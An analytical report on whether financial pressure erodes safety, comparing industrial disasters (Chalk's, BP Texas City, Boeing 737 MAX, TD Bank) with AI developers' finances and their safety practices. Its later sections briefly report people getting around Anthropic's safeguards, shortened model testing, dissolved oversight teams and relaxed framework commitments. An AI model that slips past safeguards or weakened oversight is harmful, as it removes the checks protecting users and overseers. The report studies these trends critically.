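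The NTSB's *In-flight Separation of Right Wing* (2007) traced the crash to metal fatigue. A stiffening strip inside the wing had broken, probably years earlier. Its load passed to the wing's metal skin, which also cracked, and then to a main beam. The skin formed the wall of a fuel tank, so fuel leaked, and mechanics kept replacing the sealant. Three times, someone drilled a small hole at the end of the crack in the skin to stop it spreading, but at least twice it spread past the hole. Eventually someone covered the crack, by then 16 inches long, with metal plates and left the broken strip underneath.

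The NTSB thought Chalk's had most likely fitted the plates, because they were much less corroded than a similar repair from 1992. AviationPros' *Poor Wing Repair and Weak Federal Oversight to Blame for Fatal Crash* (2007) reported that the airline's lawyer denied this.

Chalk's had repeated warnings about its maintenance before the crash. In August 2004, its captains met the director of operations to discuss visible cracks and worn rivets. One captain told investigators that pilots had reported the same fuel leak 10 to 15 times that year. Another resigned in January 2005 after writing a five-page letter about delayed and ignored maintenance. That summer, an outside engineer investigated a leak on a second aircraft and found a 22-inch crack that had roughly halved the strength of its wing structure. Chalk's repaired that aircraft but did not thoroughly inspect the wings of the one that later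 crashed, which had recently leaked six times in five days. However, two first officers called the maintenance "great", and AviationPros' *Probe Finds Maintenance Issues in Miami Crash* mentions pilots who thought it had recently improved.

It is less clear that a shortage of money caused the neglect. The maintenance supervisor told the NTSB that managers gave him all the parts and staff he needed. But the husband of the captain who died told investigators that the airline wasn't spending enough on its aircraft. The captain had also been the airline's director of safety, but could spend about two days a month on that job. The FAA's *Grumman Turbo Mallard (G-73T)*, a later review of the crash, links the poor repairs to money more directly. The airline had so few aircraft that it lost a lot of revenue whenever one was out of service, which put pressure on mechanics to work fast.

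The NTSB blamed the airline's maintenance programme and the FAA, which had not increased its inspections even after the Department of Transportation told it that Chalk's finances were weak. The airline also had no engineering department and no support from the manufacturer, and the FAA had never required an analysis of how long the wing would last. A richer airline might have hired engineers or retired the aircraft, but that is a guess. *Oversight of Air Carriers Experiencing Financial Difficulty* (Groff, 2008), a follow-up study for the NTSB, called a link between airlines' finances and safety plausible but found too little data to establish one.

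### BP's Texas City refinery

The role of money is much clearer in the explosion that killed 15 people and injured 180 at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005. The refinery had made more than $1 billion in 2004, the most of any BP refinery. But Amoco, and then BP after the two companies merged in 1999, had been cutting its budget since the early 1990s. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) gives figures for the cuts in several overlapping categories.

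| Spending at Texas City | Period | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| All capital spending | 1992–2000 | 84% |
| Maintenance | 1992–1999 | 41% |
| Capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance | 1998–1999 | 45% ($33 million) |
| Training department, shared with neighbouring BP plants | 1998–2004 | 50% |

After the merger, BP's chief executive told business units to cut cash costs by at least 25% from the 1998 level by 2001. The head of one refinery considered this unsafe and refused to make the full cut. Managers at Texas City came close to the target within a year, partly by reducing inspection staff, fire drills and training courses.

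On the day of the explosion, operators were restarting part of the refinery after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. At one point the control system indicated about 8 feet of liquid when the tower held 158. Liquid then shot out of a vent stack that dated from the 1950s and had no flare to burn off what escaped. An idling truck probably ignited the vapour. The people who died were contractors in or near temporary trailers, some only 121 feet from the vent system.

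Several of these failures involved work that BP had put off. Managers knew before the restart that the level gauge was faulty but did not have it repaired. The training department had been asking since 2000 for simulators so that operators could practise for emergencies, and its head said that cost had always been the main objection. In 2002, during another round of cost-cutting, managers decided to keep vent stacks like the one that later overflowed. Low spending was not the only cause, since the operators also departed from the written procedure and were probably exhausted. Still, few cases document so fully both a cut in safety spending and how it contributed to deaths.

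BP's managers also knew that the refinery was dangerous. In 2002 an internal study warned of a possible major accident, and a follow-up attributed the danger to a decade of reduced maintenance spending. Accidents there killed three people in 2004. In January 2005 consultants reported an exceptional fear of catastrophe among the 1,080 employees they had surveyed. On 15 March, eight days before the explosion, the site's safety plan warned that someone would probably be killed there within 12 to 18 months.

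Senior executives considered stepping in but decided against it because the injury rate had improved. That rate mostly reflects common accidents such as falls and is a poor measure of explosion risk. It was also the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus score, and it left out deaths. Safety counted for a tenth of that score, while cost targets counted for half.

Total spending would also have been a misleading guide to the refinery's safety. Its maintenance spending rose 33% in 2003–04, but much of the increase went on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. The refinery was already spending more on maintenance than similar refineries, and its managers set a target to cut spending to their level. A firm that has neglected its equipment for years may have to spend more than its rivals and still be less safe.

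The explosion caused more than $1.5 billion in losses, about 45 times the $33 million cut shown in the table. According to *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* (Dittrick, 2007), BP disagreed with parts of the board's report but didn't specify which.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing was also profitable when it developed the 737 MAX, earning about $4 billion in 2011 and $10 billion in 2018. The pressure came from Airbus, which had announced a more fuel-efficient rival, the A320neo, in 2010. After American Airlines placed a large order with Airbus, Boeing decided to put new engines on its 1960s design instead of developing a new aircraft. In 2020, after a long investigation, the majority staff of the US House transportation committee concluded that competition with Airbus had pushed Boeing to cut costs and protect the schedule.

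The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor, and Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Boeing wanted to assure airlines that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training for the new one. It had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. A safety feature that led to a training requirement could therefore be very expensive even if it cost little to build. According to one engineer's internal complaint, managers rejected a backup system for checking airspeed because of its cost and its possible effect on training.

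In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the 737 MAX's flight-control software activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing still assumed that airline pilots would react within about four seconds. In October 2018, a false sensor reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight, which crashed and killed 189 people. The FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people. Regulators then grounded the aircraft worldwide for about 20 months.

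The committee's staff blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its managers' lack of openness and weak oversight by the FAA. Indonesian investigators also found errors by Lion Air's pilots and maintenance staff. Financial pressure led to harm mainly by pushing Boeing to avoid design changes and training that might have delayed the aircraft or made it harder to sell, rather than by shrinking its safety budget.

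### TD Bank

At TD Bank, one of the ten largest retail banks in the United States, the harm was financial crime. American banks must watch for money laundering and report suspicious transactions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*, TD failed to update its anti-money-laundering programme between 2014 and 2023 because executives prioritised a "flat cost paradigm" that held down budgets across the bank. TD's profits rose sharply over the same period.

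A flat budget is effectively a cut when prices and risks are rising. At 3% inflation, a budget that stays flat buys 23% less after nine years. Meanwhile, TD was introducing new products that criminals could exploit, but from 2014 to 2022 it added no new detection scenarios to its monitoring software. The software also did not cover some categories of payment, including most cheques. From January 2018 to April 2024, 92% of the bank's transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored.

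Regulators, consultants and employees all warned TD Bank. Nicole Argentieri, the head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that staff had joked about TD being an "easy target" (*Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*). Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023. That is less than $1 for every $25,000 of unmonitored transactions, so the bank's overall figures would not have revealed the transfers.

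In October 2024 TD pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, among other charges. Its penalties totaled about $3 billion, including $1.8 billion under the plea agreement. Prosecutors blamed executives' desire to make banking convenient for customers as well as their desire to save money. Five employees also took kickbacks to help launder $39 million. The bank accepted this account in a plea bargain, so no court tested it at trial.

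### Drifting towards an accident

In 1997 the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed an explanation for accidents like these in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*. He pictured an organisation's way of working as a point inside three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the organisation, crossing the second gives staff more work than they can manage, and crossing the third makes accidents likely. Managers move away from the first boundary by cutting costs, and workers move away from the second by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both tend to bring the organisation closer to the third. Unless something counteracts this, the organisation drifts there in many small steps, each of which seems reasonable at the time.

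The third boundary is hard to see because dangerous systems usually have several safeguards, and if one fails, no accident happens as long as the others work. At Texas City, the type of vent system involved in the explosion had released clouds of flammable vapour near the ground six times between 1994 and 2004. None exploded, and the refinery kept using the system.

A cut saves money immediately, and if nothing goes wrong, the reduced budget becomes the starting point for the next round of savings. But several years without a disaster are weak evidence that a cut was safe. Suppose managers think it equally likely that a cut left the annual risk of a disaster at 1% or raised it to 3%. The chance of five years without a disaster is 95% in the first case and 86% in the second, so after five such years, the managers should still think there is a 47% chance that the cut tripled the risk.

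Texas City fits Rasmussen's account well, because the refinery's budget shrank over more than a decade and its equipment gradually deteriorated. The temporary repairs at Chalk's also became routine, but there is no record of whether its maintenance spending fell. TD Bank fits if the boundary can move as well as the organisation, because the bank's monitoring stayed much the same while the risks around it grew. Boeing fits least well, because its most serious mistakes were a few decisions about one new design.

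Drift also doesn't explain why managers discounted the warnings. In Rasmussen's account, people get too close to the boundary partly because they can't see it, but in all four cases someone inside the firm had pointed out the danger. At Texas City, the consultants' simpler explanation was that managers changed jobs often. An injury or an overspent budget counted against them straight away, while the consequences of putting off maintenance might come only after they had moved on.

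Another weakness is that investigators can usually locate the boundary only after an accident. If a firm makes cuts and has no accident, a supporter of the theory can say that the firm hasn't drifted far enough yet. The theory is more useful for understanding how a disaster developed than for predicting which firm will have one.

### Firms that cut costs without an accident

These cases can't show how often cost cuts cause harm, because investigators studied them only after something had gone badly wrong. Suppose 600 of 1,000 factories cut their safety budgets, and ten of the 1,000 later have a disaster. Even if the cuts made no difference, about six of those ten would have cut their budgets. An investigator who studied only those six would find budget cuts every time. To learn whether the cuts mattered, the investigator would also need to know how many of the other 990 factories had cut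 their budgets.

Warnings found after an accident have the same problem. After the Texas City refinery explosion, U.S. Chemical Safety Board staff reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted 370 interviews. A search that thorough might also turn up alarming emails at many refineries that have never had an explosion.

The cases show that a firm can neglect safety without being short of money, if its executives want lower costs or fear losing customers to a rival. Three of the four firms were profitable, but this doesn't show that profitable firms are as dangerous as struggling ones, because most large companies are profitable and disasters at large companies attract the most attention.

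Comparing BP's refineries could help show whether the cuts led to accidents, because the 25% target applied to all of them and some managers resisted it. If the refineries that cut less also had fewer serious accidents over the following years, that would be better evidence than the explosion alone. But Texas City's equipment had suffered from years of low investment before BP took over, so the refinery might have been more dangerous than the others even without the new cuts.

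## How much financial pressure are AI developers under?

As of December 2026, no leading AI developer appears close to running out of cash. But OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to buy far more computing power over the next few years than they could pay for at their current revenue, so both need to keep growing fast. A slowdown in AI sales would hurt Google and Meta less, because most of their revenue comes from advertising.

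### OpenAI's revenue and cash

OpenAI finished November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, nearly four times the $13.07 billion that TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) reports for 2025. But Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that annualized revenue had barely moved in two months and was about 20% below the company's expectations. OpenAI is privately held, so most figures on its finances come from leaks.

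OpenAI's annualized revenue is also partly a forecast. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, explained that the company adds its subscription income to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year.

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, more than it had planned. It has also had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round, even after reducing both the amount it sought and the valuation. But a person familiar with its finances told *Fortune* that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. That would last almost three years at the 2026 rate if OpenAI could spend all of it, but the source did not say how much is cash.

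The funding round matters because OpenAI will need more money later. In a July presentation for a computing deal, OpenAI forecast that it would burn $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. Subtracting this year's $45 billion leaves $233 billion, so it would have to raise roughly another $100 billion. The forecast, made before growth stalled, also assumed that yearly revenue would rise from about $36 billion to $350 billion. Still, a slow funding round doesn't prove that OpenAI can't raise enough money, because investors may be willing to invest at a lower price.

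### OpenAI's contracts and plans

Reports of OpenAI's computing commitments give very different totals, mainly because some count signed contracts and others count plans. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) compares two of the company's plans. The Chinese business journalist 张 (2026) gives the figure for binding contracts in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*, relying on a report by *The Information*.

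| Total to 2030 | What it covers | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | Computing target that OpenAI gave investors in February 2026 | No |
| $665 billion | Purchases of chips, power and data centres that OpenAI could not cancel, as of 31 March 2026 | Yes |
| $856 billion | Spending on computing and infrastructure in the July presentation | Only in part |

The $856 billion presumably includes most of the $665 billion, so adding them would count the same spending twice. The $191 billion difference is roughly what OpenAI planned to spend but had not yet signed for in March, though it may have signed some of those contracts since. The binding contracts exceed the February target, possibly because the target covered only computing, while the contracts also cover power and buildings.

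The binding contracts average $140 billion a year from April 2026 to the end of 2030, or 2.8 times OpenAI's annualized revenue of $50 billion. The table shows how that ratio would change if revenue grew by the same percentage each year to the planned $350 billion, and if it stayed flat.

| Year | Revenue on plan ($ billion) | Commitments divided by revenue, on plan | Commitments divided by revenue, no growth |
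|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 64 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 2028 | 112 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 2029 | 198 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 2030 | 350 | 0.4 | 2.8 |

Without growth, OpenAI would be at least $90 billion short each year, before paying any staff, and its $130 billion would last about 17 months instead of almost three years. This calculation is crude because the payments are not evenly spread. OpenAI's revenue and cash burn for 2026 total only about $81 billion, which has to cover all its costs, so its yearly computing bill is probably below $140 billion now and will be above it later.

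Cash burn can also understate financial pressure. Between May and July, OpenAI's forecast of its cash burn to 2030 fell from about $305 billion to $278 billion, even though its spending plans had grown since February. Stan attributes the drop to partners financing much of the construction. OpenAI needs less cash at first, but it will have to pay those partners for years to use what they build.

### Anthropic after its listing

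Anthropic is much closer to making a profit. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue in this table is an estimate based on Landymore's report that its sales grew 50% from the second quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 ($ billion) | OpenAI revenue | OpenAI operating profit or loss | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.7 | −9.3 | 4.7 | −1.7 |
| Second | 6.7 | −12.3 | 11.6 | +1.0 |
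| Third | About 10 | −13.5 | 17.0 | −0.6 |

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) traces the third-quarter loss to two costs that Anthropic described in its amended prospectus. The company spent $5 billion on computing power at short notice, which costs much more than power ordered years ahead. It also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

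Anthropic's net loss for the first half of the year was far larger, at $80.7 billion, but this is a poor guide to its finances. It had issued notes that investors could exchange for shares. These notes gained value as the company did, and accounting rules treat that gain as a loss to the company. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's cash flow over the same six months was positive, at $3.9 billion. The November listing then raised $81 billion, though the company may not have received all of it, because the prospectus also let existing shareholders sell some of their shares.

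Anthropic's compute commitments are even larger than OpenAI's, but they run for much longer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Almost all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. Articles based on the first version of the prospectus gave totals from $475 billion to $750 billion, partly because some counted only cloud contracts and others added leases.

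The commitments up to 2030 average $106 billion a year. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, the commitments would be 1.6 times revenue. If revenue doubled, they would be 0.8 times revenue. Without growth, the shortfall would be at least $38 billion a year before staff and other costs. The $131 billion that Anthropic held before the listing would cover a $38 billion annual shortfall for more than three years.

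Anthropic can't count on keeping its present revenue, however. About 80% of it comes from businesses that pay by usage, and many of them can leave with little or no notice. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that, as of June, customers' contracts guaranteed Anthropic only about $10.8 billion of future revenue. That is less than a sixth of what it must pay for computing and infrastructure in the year starting in October. Anthropic told investors that it must expand rapidly to meet its commitments, but that it expects its growth to slow.

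Anthropic told prospective shareholders in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance their financial interests against those of the people it affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), it also acknowledged that people had already got around its safeguards, which it called "incomplete". In November it added that AI might "imminently" speed up its own research enough to trigger further requirements under its safety framework.

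Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, its prospectus told investors that it would fall behind its rivals unless its AI could help build better AI, and that it would not slow development unless the rest of the industry did too. A company selling shares has a reason to sound commercially minded, so the prospectus may not reliably predict how Anthropic will behave. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the political scientist Sarah Kreps, who expects "the real test" to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

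### Google, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta can pay for AI development out of advertising profits. If their AI products sold badly for a year, they could still pay for their data centres, although their shareholders might object. But building the data centres is expensive enough that Google's parent company, Alphabet, has sold large amounts of bonds since 2025.

xAI belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, so its ability to keep spending depends on SpaceX's other businesses and investors. SpaceX also rents computing power to one of xAI's rivals. According to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for the use of its Colossus data centres. Later deals raised the possible total to $120.5 billion. This income reduces the pressure on xAI, but it also means that SpaceX would suffer if Anthropic ran into trouble.

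The three kinds of financial pressure therefore affect the developers differently.

| Developer | Shortage of cash | Fixed obligations | Demands from investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not yet, but it must raise more before 2030 | About 2.8 times revenue | Strong, because it needs new investors and plans to list in 2027 |
| Anthropic | None apparent | About 1.6 times revenue | Strong since the listing, though the founders hold 50.1% of most votes |
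| Google and Meta | None apparent | Large, but advertising profits support them | Similar to those on other large listed companies |
| xAI | Depends on SpaceX | Not separately known | Mostly directed at SpaceX |

Anthropic's high share price puts pressure on the company. On 4 December, its shares were trading 45% above their listing price. Anthropic could raise money cheaply by selling more shares, but buyers at that price are counting on a lot of growth.

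### Who borrows to build a data centre

AI developers usually leave most of the borrowing to other companies. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes how such leases help landlords borrow.

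Suppose a landlord wants to build a data centre for $10 billion. Before construction begins, an AI developer signs a 15-year lease at $1.2 billion a year. Because of the lease, a bank lends the landlord $8 billion at 7% interest, and the landlord puts in the other $2 billion. If the landlord defaults, the bank can take the building and collect the rent directly. The landlord needs about $880 million a year to repay the loan and $100 million to run the building, so the rent covers both with some left over. The developer's rent therefore pays off the debt, even though the debt is in the landlord's accounts.

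The chips in a data center often have a different owner from the building. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging a loan of about $36 billion to a special-purpose company, set up only to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* lists three classes of debt, of about $6 billion, $25 billion and $4.5 billion. In deals like this, the lease payments go to the safest class first, and the riskiest class takes the first losses. Broadcom, which works with Google on the chips, was to protect the safer classes if the chips lost too much value. In June, no one had publicly confirmed that the deal had closed.

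Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, also borrow. Amazon and Google can borrow on the strength of their whole business, while smaller companies such as CoreWeave borrow against their chips and customer contracts. If a developer has promised to pay for computing power even if it goes unused, lenders can be more confident that the cloud company will repay them. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculated that Anthropic owes at least $276.2 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft on those terms.

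Suppliers sometimes also lend to the developer. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) describes an Amazon credit line that becomes available to Anthropic as Amazon delivers computing power. The three big cloud companies also own stakes in Anthropic, buy its products and compete with it.

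The longest contracts are for electricity. Some of Anthropic's power and data centre agreements last 20 years, with prices that rise every year and no limit on the fuel costs it may have to cover. Its leases on chips from Broadcom last only five years. If AI needs less computing power than expected, Anthropic could stop paying for the chips long before it could stop paying for the power.

### What happens if a developer cannot pay

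A developer in financial trouble would probably start by asking its suppliers for lower prices or later deliveries. The suppliers might agree, because they could struggle to find another customer. If the developer went bankrupt, American law would let it abandon leases it no longer wanted, and its landlords would have to claim compensation alongside its other creditors.

Suppose the developer in the example goes bankrupt and the landlord can only find a new tenant who will pay $720 million a year. After the landlord pays running costs, $620 million is left, about $260 million less than the annual loan payments. At an interest rate of 7%, 15 years of that income is worth about $5.6 billion today. The landlord would lose its entire $2 billion, and the bank would lose about $2.4 billion of the $8 billion it lent.

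Lenders to a special-purpose company that owns chips could do worse than lenders to one that owns buildings, because chips lose their value sooner. A cloud company might be left with loans to repay and no customer for its computing power. The developer's largest suppliers could lose a customer, an investment and a loan at the same time, which gives them a reason to rescue the developer. OpenAI has similar ties. According to 张, 45% of OpenAI's spending in the first quarter of 2026 went to companies connected with it, such as Microsoft and SoftBank.

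The damage could also spread to financially healthy developers. Banks that had lost money on one data centre would charge more to finance the next, or refuse to lend. Investors already treat these companies as connected. On 4 December, amid the reports about OpenAI's revenue, shares in CoreWeave fell 12% and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 8%, although Nvidia's chief executive had also faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before.

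### Is the strain overstated?

OpenAI's two-month revenue stall might be temporary. The company says that the annualized revenue of its business products doubled in the third quarter and that its advertising sales are growing quickly. It also mistakenly undercharged most users of its new GPT-6.2 models. Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B* quotes an OpenAI employee who said that, after the correction, subscribers would reach their limits on the most powerful model 40% faster. Some of them may pay for more usage. But the models came out on 17 November and OpenAI had fixed the error by 25 November, so the error explains little of the stall.

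The headline totals also make the commitments sound more rigid than they are. Sean points out that Anthropic pays the three cloud companies only as they deliver the computing power, so if a data centre opens a year late, its payments start late too. Either side could leave the original SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice. OpenAI has not published its contracts, so outsiders can't tell how many have similar terms.

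In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company bases its plans on a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible. That implies about a one in ten chance that growth will be even slower than planned. Anthropic's fixed purchase commitments, excluding leases, then rose from $54.6 billion at the end of 2025 to about $265.6 billion six months later. Revenue was also growing very quickly, so the company's plans may be as cautious as before, but Amodei spoke before this increase, so his remark isn't evidence that they are.

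The best reason to think the strain is overstated is that computing power is scarce. Anthropic told investors that its customers want more computing power than it can supply, and it paid extra in the third quarter to get more at short notice. If OpenAI had signed up for too much, it might be able to pass some of its contracts to Anthropic or another rival, perhaps at a profit. This would work if OpenAI were losing customers to its rivals, but not if demand for AI fell everywhere, because every developer would then be trying to get rid of computing power at once.

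## Have AI developers cut safety work under financial pressure?

Nobody has shown that a leading AI developer cut its safety work because it needed money. OpenAI has given safety researchers far less computing power than it promised, broken up several safety teams and given testers less time with at least one major model. But it often had plenty of money at the time, and competition, changes of strategy and quarrels among its leaders explain most of these events at least as well as financial pressure does. In the summer of 2026, while its losses were growing, OpenAI held back a model and paid for new safeguards.

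In a convincing case, a developer would cut the staff, computing power or testing time it devotes to safety, or weaken a published safety commitment, soon after a change in its finances such as a failed funding round. No other explanation would fit better, and ideally a richer developer in the same market would not have done the same.

The answer also depends on whether one measures the amount of safety work or its share of the company's work. If a developer grows from 1,000 employees to 3,000 and its safety staff from 100 to 150, it has 50% more safety staff, but their share of the workforce has fallen from 10% to 5%. Whether that is a cut depends on how fast the danger grows as the company grows, which nobody can measure well.

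### What the companies disclose

Developers don't regularly report their safety budgets or how many people work on safety. Anthropic estimated that safety used 6% of its research computing, but the estimate covers only eight days. OpenAI's clearest figure is the roughly 20% in extra computing that its new monitoring requires. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company says it will not bill customers for this, so the cost falls on OpenAI, which already loses money. But the system covers only the riskiest work, and the figure doesn't show OpenAI's total safety spending.

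Most of the other evidence comes from current and former employees. They may know a lot, but those who resign over safety are more likely to talk to reporters than contented colleagues are. Others may have kept quiet for financial reasons. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's shares and would change the agreements.

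### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the work. Less than a year later it dissolved the team. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it had never received close to 20%, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. A later *New Yorker* investigation put the share at 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

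OpenAI's promise covered only the computing power it had "secured to date" in July 2023, so the promised amount would shrink as a share of the company's total as that total grew. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by then and gave the team 20 of them, five in each of the four years. If the company used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year after that, the team's share would fall from 5% in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth.

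One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the computing power in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it dissolved the team before the fourth year.

Chips were scarce in 2023, and any that the team used were unavailable for products. The team also lost its most powerful advocate, Ilya Sutskever, who led it with Jan Leike. As a board member, Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Altman was back within days, and Sutskever never returned to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team then found it even harder to get computing power. Another said the team had struggled to get it from the beginning. If so, the dispute over Altman can't be the whole explanation.

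Leike resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company needed to keep improving its safety work. They described relying more on tests of the models OpenAI was building and less on theories about future ones. That may have been a real change of strategy, although it also suited a company that wanted to release products.

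### Dissolved teams and departing researchers

OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 people left when the company dissolved it and reassigned them. Fortune (2024) reported that at least eight more researchers had left OpenAI by August 2024, including the co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned that April, estimated that the number of people at OpenAI working on the long-term safety of advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Departures from OpenAI did not always reduce safety research across the industry, since Leike moved to Anthropic and continued similar research there.

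OpenAI later dissolved two more teams, called AGI readiness and mission alignment. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that it had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. Of these events, this one is the most directly connected to investors. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing.

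OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. By both accounts, separate senior staff now handle the different risks. Constantin worried that no single team would have an overview of all the risks. Apparently nobody lost a job, so the change may not have saved any money.

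It was also one of about five reorganisations at OpenAI that year, and several business executives left too, according to a summary of *Financial Times* reporting by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Brockman said the company wanted to build research, safety and security more deeply into how it develops its models. The head of the preparedness team moved to studying the dangers of AI that can improve itself, which looks more like a change of priorities than a cut. But several other safety staff left, including Johannes Heidecke, who had led OpenAI's safety systems. Without staff numbers, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI replaced them.

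### Less time for testing

The clearest reduction is in testing time. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4 in 2023 but only days to examine a newer model, o3, two years later, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One tester called the new schedule "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. METR, an independent AI evaluator, said it had "relatively little time" with o3 and had tested it more briefly than its predecessor, o1, in a blog post quoted in TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*.

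The tests may have become less thorough as well as shorter. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning models, or training them further on specialised material, as part of its checks for dangerous abilities such as helping to make biological weapons. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that ordinary questions miss. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had fine-tuned only older, weaker models for these checks. A former employee also criticised the company for testing unfinished versions of its models instead of the ones it released.

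OpenAI replied that the unfinished versions were nearly identical to the final ones and that automation had made testing more efficient. Heidecke, who had not yet left OpenAI, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

GPT-4 may also be a misleading comparison. OpenAI has since improved its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A company that releases ten models a year and tests each for a week still spends ten weeks a year on testing, and many of those models will differ little from the one before. But METR pointed out that longer tests usually find more, and automation is least helpful for dangers nobody has thought to test for.

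People involved in the testing said OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Google, Meta and xAI. They did not mention a need to save money, and a company trying to do that would cut other things before testing time. The tests cost little compared with the revenue from releasing a major model a few months earlier.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

A few days after the *Financial Times* report on testing, OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI may now relax its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than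 the rival's.

The clause is partly reasonable, because if criminals can already get dangerous help from one company's model, another company protects few people by refusing the same help. Its conditions also limit how far standards can fall, since OpenAI must stay more careful than the rival it is responding to. But if every developer adopted such a clause, the least careful one would set the minimum for all.

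The same revision removed persuasion from the risks that the framework tracks. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) highlighted this change because AI could spread disinformation or manipulate people on a large scale. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for users and its investigations of misuse, so the framework no longer makes a model's release depend on how persuasive it is. Other parts of the revision were stricter. OpenAI promised to publish more about its safeguards, and it required protections for models with the most dangerous abilities during development as well as before release. In 2026 that requirement helped delay one of its most important models.

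Anthropic's original 2023 policy went further than OpenAI's because it included a promise to pause development. When the company rewrote the policy in February 2026, it dropped the promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. It argued that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research on the most advanced models.

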